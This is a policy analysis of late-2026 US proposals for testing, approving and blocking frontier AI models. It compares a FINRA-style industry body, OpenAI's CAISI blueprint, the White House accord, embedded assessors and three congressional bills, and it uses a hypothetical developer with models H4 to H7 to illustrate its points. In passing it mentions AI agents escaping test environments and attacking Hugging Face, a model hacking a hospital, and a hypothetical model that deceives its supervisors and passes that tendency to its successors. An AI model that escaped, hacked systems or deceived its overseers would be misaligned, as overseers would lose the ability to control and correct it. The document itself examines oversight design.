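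Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing, up to thirty days before release. The tests would look for dangerous capabilities in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with the parts that concern national security. Developers would be consulted on the early tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

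Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. This is prior approval, and it would give the body control over both testing and release. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough, what would count as a pass or how a developer could appeal. Congress would presumably have to settle these points by statute, since a private body cannot make its own tests compulsory. The courts would probably also require a public agency to have final authority.

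Under this plan, the secretary who dislikes Halden's chief executive could not block H4 on their own, but Halden might worry about its competitors instead. If there are about five frontier developers and each has a board seat, four of the industry members would gain from every month H4 stayed off the market. Hassabis wants a majority of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). An independent majority would help if those experts had no ties to the five companies.

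The small number of developers would also make the budget fragile. A developer that disliked its test results could leave a voluntary body, which might then lose a fifth of its funding. By contrast, a broker that leaves FINRA generally has to stop trading, and the loss of its fees would barely affect FINRA's budget.

Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough. He does not say who would judge the danger or how long a slowdown could last. Competitors who agree to hold back products normally risk an antitrust case, so they would need legal protection. Whoever granted it would have considerable influence over the industry's pace.

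Hassabis told Axios that the export control order on Anthropic's models had been "a bit of a wake-up call". He hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the day it opened, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Such an agency could act sooner against a dangerous model, but officials could also block models before anyone knew how well the tests worked.

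### The White House plan and OpenAI's blueprint

On July 17, three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator modeled on FINRA. According to Lau and colleagues, the regulator would vet the safety of AI models "with industry input". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in developing the plan. The regulator would evidently have controlled testing, but it was less clear whether it could have blocked a release.

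OpenAI had already proposed a different arrangement in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on June 2. The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, would evaluate the most capable models before release, and evaluation would become compulsory once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a model. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

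| Proposal | Who would control testing | Who would decide on release |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, first stage | The industry-funded body | The developer |
| Hassabis, later stage | The industry-funded body | The body, because a model must pass |
| White House plan reported in July | A new independent regulator | Unclear |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | The developer |

Suppose CAISI finds that an ordinary hacker can get around H4's filters in an afternoon. Halden could publish that finding, add that it disagrees and release H4 the same day. A hostile secretary could do little more than arrange for a harsh report. The blueprint would give the government one stronger power, since it would bar federal agencies from using a frontier system on their own computers without a recognized safety evaluation. If neither CAISI nor any other recognized evaluator finished testing H4, Halden could still sell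 it to everyone except the government.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a line-by-line critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that a "mandatory" evaluation of this kind is close to advisory, because publishing a warning does not prevent the release. Khan also points out that the deadline makes the system weakest when CAISI is busiest. She suggests a limited extension in place of automatic release. That seems a sensible compromise if the statute allows only one extension, since an agency that can keep extending its own deadline could block a release indefinitely.

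OpenAI also wants CAISI to certify private assessors, who would periodically examine the largest developers, including the models they use only internally. Khan doubts this is necessary. Governments usually turn to private assessors when their own staff would have too much work, but with roughly five developers, government testers might be quicker to set up and more independent. The testers would need to be competent, however, and CAISI had lost two directors by August.

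Who writes the tests may matter more than who runs them. CAISI would develop its methods with the developers, partly from measurements they supplied. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the developers' expertise, but wants it to publish the methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final decision on what they contain. Otherwise Halden could help write the definition of danger that the government then applied to H4.

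### Separating the standard, the equipment and the test

Two former government AI officials and a colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, took up the FINRA idea in July. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, thought it could be a reasonable answer but listed five questions that its supporters had not resolved:

1. Can a body be independent of the companies that fund it? They cite the credit rating agencies, and add that a board can drift toward the industry as its public members acquire new conflicts of interest.
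2. How should it handle secrets? FINRA's examinations do not produce information that is itself a national security asset, but a test that shows how to attack a power grid would. Foreign spies would have good reason to break into a body with early access to every frontier model.
3. Would anyone else accept its verdicts? Allied governments may not want an American body funded by American companies to set international standards, and the public may distrust one that ignores privacy and jobs.
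4. Will it have enough access and talent? Evaluators see what companies choose to show them, usually one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. Most of the people able to do the work are in industry.
5. Can anyone measure the danger reliably? Models outgrow benchmarks, published results often omit their uncertainty, and a certificate may be out of date after the next update.

Nguyen and colleagues would answer the first question by dividing the work among three kinds of organization. One would write the safety specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and would take no money from AI companies. The companies would pay for shared testing infrastructure, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that builds benchmarks. Institutions with a record of public service would run the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing RAND, a research organization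 with long experience of classified work, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

Halden would then help to pay for the equipment that tests H4, but could not use its money to influence the pass mark or the result. This separates funding from standards more than FINRA does, where one board approves the rules, the budget and the fees. The specifications would still need funding, and if Congress or the Commerce Department provided it, an official could threaten the budget of a group whose standard seemed too strict or too lenient. A foundation might be a safer source, though it isn't accountable to voters. Nguyen and colleagues also don't say who could stop a release after a bad result, which is the decision most open to abuse.

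Some of their other suggestions would limit officials more directly. They would publish general ratings, give detailed findings only to the developer and classify only the most dangerous details. They want these categories fixed at the start because officials tend to classify more and more without defined limits. Under the June executive order, by contrast, the tests of hacking ability are entirely classified. In their proposal, a small group with security clearances could give the test designers intelligence about threats, but the government would not write the tests.

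They would also make developers promise both money and access for several years, including access to unreleased models, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw one while still providing the other. Like Ball, they doubt the value of certifying a single version of a model. They would instead certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and have the body state openly that its early verdicts were provisional.

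### Four commitments on one page

The administration then chose a much lighter approach. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred name for AI) with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The leaders of Microsoft and several other technology companies attended the meeting but did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* shows that the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which some articles discuss as a separate agreement, is the accord's subtitle.

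Each company made four commitments, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* sets out:

- It will have "robust internal controls" that monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
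- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board will oversee the process and receive the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law later. It is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

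The accord has no equivalent of FINRA or the SEC. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no testing method. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish what its auditor finds, whereas Illinois will require auditors' reports to be published in redacted form. If Halden signed, it would write its own controls, choose the auditor and decide whether to release H4. However, the first commitment covers models during training, so it could apply to an escape like the one that damaged Hugging Face.

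Officials met the signatories on December 3 to set dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. SpaceX appeared on the White House's list in place of xAI.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

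A company must hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the minimum standards, so an early audit may have little to measure the company against. An auditor hired early could help improve the standards, but would then be checking its own advice.

### How the FTC could enforce a voluntary promise

A company can face legal consequences for breaking a voluntary promise. The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. If Halden tells customers that an outside auditor checks its models but never hires one, it may have deceived them. The FTC would have to show that the statement was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company violates the order.

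Some promises would be much easier to enforce than others. It will be easy to check whether Halden has an auditor on December 31, but lawyers could argue for years about whether its controls are "robust". A promise to "aim" for a board meeting commits a company to very little. The best evidence may be the announcements due by the end of December, because they will be in the companies' own words and will probably be more specific than the accord.

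The Cato Institute likes much of this arrangement. It thinks that audits may find faults before they do harm, that public promises give the government some means of punishing bad actors, and that letting companies choose auditors who need no government license avoids the usual problems of licensing. Weil would see that last feature as the main defect. Cato objects that the accord describes the companies' duties in detail but barely describes the government's. It asks whether a good audit protects a company from legal action, whether failure would bring a financial penalty or another export control order, and whether officials would wait for the FTC's case to finish before imposing their own sanctions. It also asks who decides whether controls are robust.

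These questions matter because the president can now fire the FTC's commissioners. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the AI task force that Trump created in the fall, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The task force plans a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection among the FTC, the Justice Department and other agencies, but did not discuss new laws or regulations at its first meeting, according to UA.News' *President Trump's task force to commission report on AI risks*.

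The FTC can also interpret the ban on deception broadly. In July it proposed a policy statement warning that companies could violate the ban by designing chatbots to produce "ideological objectives", as Lau and colleagues describe. With such a broad reading, the FTC could find almost any safety promise misleading if the president disliked the company that made it, and ignore a plain breach by a company he favored. The accused company could at least defend itself in court.

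Cato also worries about companies that did not sign. If Halden stayed out, the FTC could not accuse it of breaking the accord. A court might treat the four commitments as ordinary good practice and find Halden negligent for ignoring them, but that could take years. Halden would then be following rules its largest competitors wrote without it.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two signatories have given outside organizations access on published terms. Anthropic announced in October that six employees of the nonprofit METR now had access much like that of Anthropic's own staff (*An update on independent evaluators*). OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

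| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Assessors publish independently |
| Company's power over a report | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request a delay |

On these terms METR seems to have the stronger position at Anthropic, although Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI has let in more organizations, but an assessor with an agreed scope may not be free to follow a problem outside it. What counts as confidential also matters a great deal. Khan made this point about OpenAI's blueprint, whose permitted reasons for redaction were broad enough to cover almost anything. She suggested giving a regulator the full text and having someone other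 than the company settle disputes over what to remove. Neither change would require giving the regulator power over releases.

Delaying a finding could matter as much as redacting it. If an assessor found in February that H4's filters did not work but agreed not to report this until April, customers would have been using H4 for a month before they learned of the problem.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Their access may be similar, but a bank does not choose its examiners, and they report to an agency that can order the bank to change its practices. METR can publish a report and hope that customers, journalists or officials act on it. This gives officials no new power to abuse, but the company still decides what to do about a dangerous model. No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep its assessors, so either could decline to renew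 an arrangement after an embarrassing report. The multiyear commitments that Nguyen and colleagues recommend would make this harder.

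## Three bills before Congress at the end of 2026

In December 2026, members of Congress published two proposals that would give the federal government more power over frontier models than the July FRONTIER Act would. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Lori Trahan had also revised the FRONTIER Act, so far without the support of her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte.

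According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three bills would have a regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ in who does the testing and how much discretion officials have.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | No binding federal safety standard | The Commerce Department regulator | The government |
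| Who tests? | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Who can block a model, and on what finding? | The commerce secretary, for an "imminent catastrophic risk" (July text) | The government, by withholding approval | The commerce secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| How long does a block last? | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time (July text) | Until the government approves the model | The sponsors' announcement gives no limit |
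| Who reviews it? | A federal court, after a final order (July text) | A federal court, unless the bill limits ordinary judicial review | A federal court, unless the bill limits ordinary judicial review |

### What Trahan changed

The revised FRONTIER Act keeps the private verifiers and the power to block a model, but drops the July bill's preemption of stricter state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes two additions that Politico reported while Trahan was still working on the text. One would expand the reporting of safety incidents. The other would require disclosures and audits about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

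Neither Politico's account nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison mentions a change to the July limits on emergency orders, so the table gives the July terms. If the requirements for written reasons, a hearing and expiry dates survive, a secretary with a grudge against Halden would have to keep justifying an order against H4.

The additions give officials more information without giving them a new way to stop a model. Under the July text, Halden would already have to report regularly on the risks of using H5 in its own laboratory. An auditor of recursive self-improvement could also determine how much of H6 was designed by H5, and whether anyone at Halden understood the design. But if the auditor found that nobody understood it, the government would have no binding safety standard to apply. It could publish the finding, or call the danger imminent and suspend the model.

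Whichever bill Congress passed would also need something like the July text's exclusivity clause. Without one, Halden could satisfy the new regulator and still receive an export control letter like the one Anthropic got in June.

### Approval before release

Schiff argues that AI companies cannot police themselves because there is "too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem", as MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports. If Halden spent two extra months improving H4's filters while its competitors released their models, Halden would lose customers and the public would be little safer. A rule that applied to every developer would remove most of this disadvantage. Schiff adds in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress already made the mistake of letting social media companies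 regulate themselves.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed the voluntary White House accord he signed in September, but he similarly argues that the public could be in danger if even one company broke its commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

These are good arguments for compulsory rules, but they don't favor approval before release over an annual audit, which is also compulsory. The case for approval before release depends on the older argument that some harms are irreversible. It also depends on officials being able to recognize a dangerous model, which was doubtful in 2023 and is still difficult.

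Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime that in effect formalizes what the Trump administration already does. Formalizing it would have some advantages for Halden. A company can usually challenge a refusal under a statute in court, whereas in June OpenAI had only an informal request to contest. But the administration has so far intervened against only a few models, and the MONITOR Act would make every developer of an advanced model wait for permission.

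The secretary's discretion would depend heavily on whether the verifier's report is binding. If the law required approval whenever a licensed verifier found H4 acceptable, a secretary who disliked Halden's chief executive could do little except act against the verifier. If the report were only advice, the secretary could refuse approval even when the report was favorable. A judge might find such a refusal arbitrary, but H4 would be off the market during the case.

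The other danger is delay, which a competing bill addresses. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models before release. The agency would have thirty days, with the option of thirty more. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This is close to the limited extension that Khan suggested for OpenAI's blueprint. An official could not block H4 by ignoring it, but could still respond on time with a recommendation that Halden had no practical way to follow.

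### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself" and that companies are writing their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Maloy, the Republican sponsor, says developers should show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Both statements appear in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

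Government evaluators would not need Halden's business, so they would avoid the conflict of interest that Weil found in private verification. Halden could not dismiss them after an embarrassing report, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI could dismiss their present assessors. They would also see H5 while it was still in the laboratory, as OpenAI's agents were when they attacked Hugging Face. Gottheimer's further reason for using public testers is that outside organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

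The clearances are an advantage, at least for tests involving military networks or weapons. Capacity is a weaker argument, because the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, would compete with the private verifiers and the companies for the same small group of experts.

Permanent access also creates a risk that occasional testing does not, because the evaluators would know about Halden's unreleased models and their faults months before the public did. If they answered to the secretary, the secretary would know too, and could time an order to do the most damage. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting what evaluators may pass on and requiring them to give Halden the same findings at the same time. The July FRONTIER text already has a similar rule for private verifiers.

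The draft gives the government more discretion than either of the other bills does. The government would write the safety standards, test models against them and decide whether they can be released. According to Hashim and colleagues, the secretary could also block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. If that power applies to a model that has met all the standards, the standards protect Halden much less than they appear to, because the secretary could still block the model on the basis of a broad principle.

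The sponsors promise "due process" and describe the emergency power as "targeted", for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". If the bill used those words as its legal test and gave them their ordinary meaning, it would restrain the secretary more than the July FRONTIER text, which defines "imminent" loosely. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text from experts and congressional committees, so the details could change.

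One part of the draft relies on courts instead of the secretary by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face would have a strong claim against OpenAI under this rule. The hospital that H4 shut down might not, because a customer told H4 to break in, so the action was intended. This approach is the opposite of Ball's 2025 proposal, which would have protected certified developers from lawsuits. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable under ordinary tort law even when they follow the new safety rules.

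### Limits on the growth of capabilities

The most unusual part of the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI make each company set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to their development. CAISI could also require specified levels of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

Such limits on growth give people time to look for faults in AI systems. Without them, testing before release may come too late if the systems are improving one another. Suppose H5 designs H6 in a month, and H6 designs H7 in a week. Halden's evaluators might still be writing their report on H5 when H7 is finished. If H5 had a hidden fault, such as a tendency to deceive its supervisors, it might pass the fault on to its successors before anyone found it.

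Limits on inputs would probably be the easiest to enforce, since computing power is fairly easy to count. But as their methods improve, developers can get more capability from the same amount of computation, and AI researchers would presumably speed that up. Limits on capability target the danger directly, but somebody has to choose how to measure capability. H6 might be twice as good as H5 at finding software flaws and no better at biology, and CAISI would have to decide whether capability had doubled or had not grown in the area that mattered.

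The form of the limit would also affect competition. If the leading model scored 100 on some scale and Halden's H4 scored 25, a rule that no company may more than double its score in a year would let the leader reach 200 after a year and Halden only 50. Halden could never catch up while the leader kept growing at the maximum rate. A common ceiling, such as 150 for everyone until safeguards improve, would stop the leader first and let Halden catch up. CAISI could have honest reasons for choosing either form, so favoritism would be hard to prove.

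Under a simpler rule in Amodei's legislative proposal of November 30, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future models. If Congress wrote the number into the statute, no official could lengthen the wait for a company out of favor, and everyone would know in advance when it ended. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version, and says it has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A waiting period does not limit how powerful the next model can be, so Amodei also proposes letting the government block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass certain thresholds without matching progress in safeguards. That would bring back much of the government's discretion.

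Limits on American developers would not slow Chinese ones. President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responds that tighter controls on chip exports would preserve the American lead and let companies be careful without falling behind. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these controls because it is one of the companies whose lead they would protect.

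Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than a slowdown and permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Even a ban can leave officials discretion if its definition is vague. A summary of the bill quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) includes systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Frontier models already do that in some fields and not in others, so officials would have wide discretion to decide which models were illegal.

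### What happens to stronger state laws

None of the three bills would preempt stronger state laws. The July FRONTIER Act would, as would a Senate draft that John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. The federal government alone would then have decided whether to act.

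Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". If a future commerce secretary ignored violations by a friendly company, California's attorney general could still enforce SB 53, and Illinois could still require its audits. Keeping state enforcement is probably the best protection in the bills against an administration that refuses to regulate.

State law offers no protection against a federal government that regulates out of spite. A state can add to the federal requirements but cannot excuse Halden from them, so no governor could put H4 back on the market after the secretary had blocked it. Stronger state laws would also give more officials the chance to obstruct a company they disliked. If California adopted the emergency shutdowns that its experts recommended in November, Halden would have to stay on acceptable terms with both the governor and the secretary.

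This would burden developers, since the states' duties already start on different dates and cover different things. Connecticut has added a narrower set of rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam's *United States*, a guide from the law firm Baker McKenzie. Halden might need a federal verifier, an Illinois auditor and eventually a California verifier, all running similar tests on H4. Few organizations can do this work, so the duplication would use up scarce experts' time as well as money. States could avoid much of the duplication by accepting the federal verifier's report, as the two cities in Clark and Hadfield's drone example would accept each other's licenses.

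People would also argue about which law is stronger. Suppose the final federal law requires a report within 72 hours, as the July text does. California allows fifteen days, but might later cover more kinds of incident. A court comparing the laws as a whole would have to decide whether speed or breadth matters more. If it compared them one provision at a time, Halden would follow the federal deadline for incidents that both laws cover and California's rules for the rest. That seems workable, and Congress could write that approach into the statute.

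The strictest state could set policy for the whole country. Halden cannot easily build a separate H4 for California, so a California rule about how it trains or tests the model would affect customers in Texas, who have no vote in California. Trahan accepted this argument in June, when she said a single standard made sense for building models. Her revision gives up some of that uniformity in return for protection against a weak federal regulator.

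### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers had strongly influenced their vote. None of the three bills is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a draft. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

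*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that, before the elections, some Democrats feared Republicans would push through a bill of their own in the last weeks of the old Congress. In the new Congress, Democrats will decide which bills get hearings, so Trahan will no longer need Obernolte to get one. Democrats have not settled who will be in charge. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders reportedly oppose one because it would take work away from them.

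Democrats will still need Republican votes. Under the Senate's usual rules, a bill needs 60 votes to advance, four more than Democrats have. Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and overriding a veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and the other two bills have none.

Some of the ideas have wider support than the bills. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue". Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and outside audits. A bill with those elements would be closer to the FRONTIER Act than to the other two. Approval before release and limits on growth will probably be much harder to pass.

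Democrats also gained six governorships in the elections, for a total of 30, and won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. If Congress leaves stronger state laws in place, these officials could affect AI regulation sooner than a new federal regulator could.

Howard Lutnick, who signed the order against Fable, is still commerce secretary after the elections and would be the first to use any of these powers if Congress acted soon. Democrats who want a strong regulator would therefore be giving more power to an official whom House Democrats are investigating. They are looking into whether Nvidia holdings associated with his family influenced his decisions, after lawmakers criticized him for not acting earlier against a company suspected of smuggling AI chips to China. The department says it followed proper procedure in that case.

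The SAFE AI Act's timetable makes this problem worse. The secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take eighteen months to start. If the bill became law in January 2027, the current administration could suspend models for a year and a half before most of the new system began in July 2028, six months before the next president takes office. Hashim and colleagues criticize the delay because AI is advancing so quickly. Officials would also have the strongest power in the bill well before they had to write down what makes a model safe enough. Congress could require the secretary to publish interim criteria within a few weeks, or make emergency orders issued before the standards exist expire sooner.
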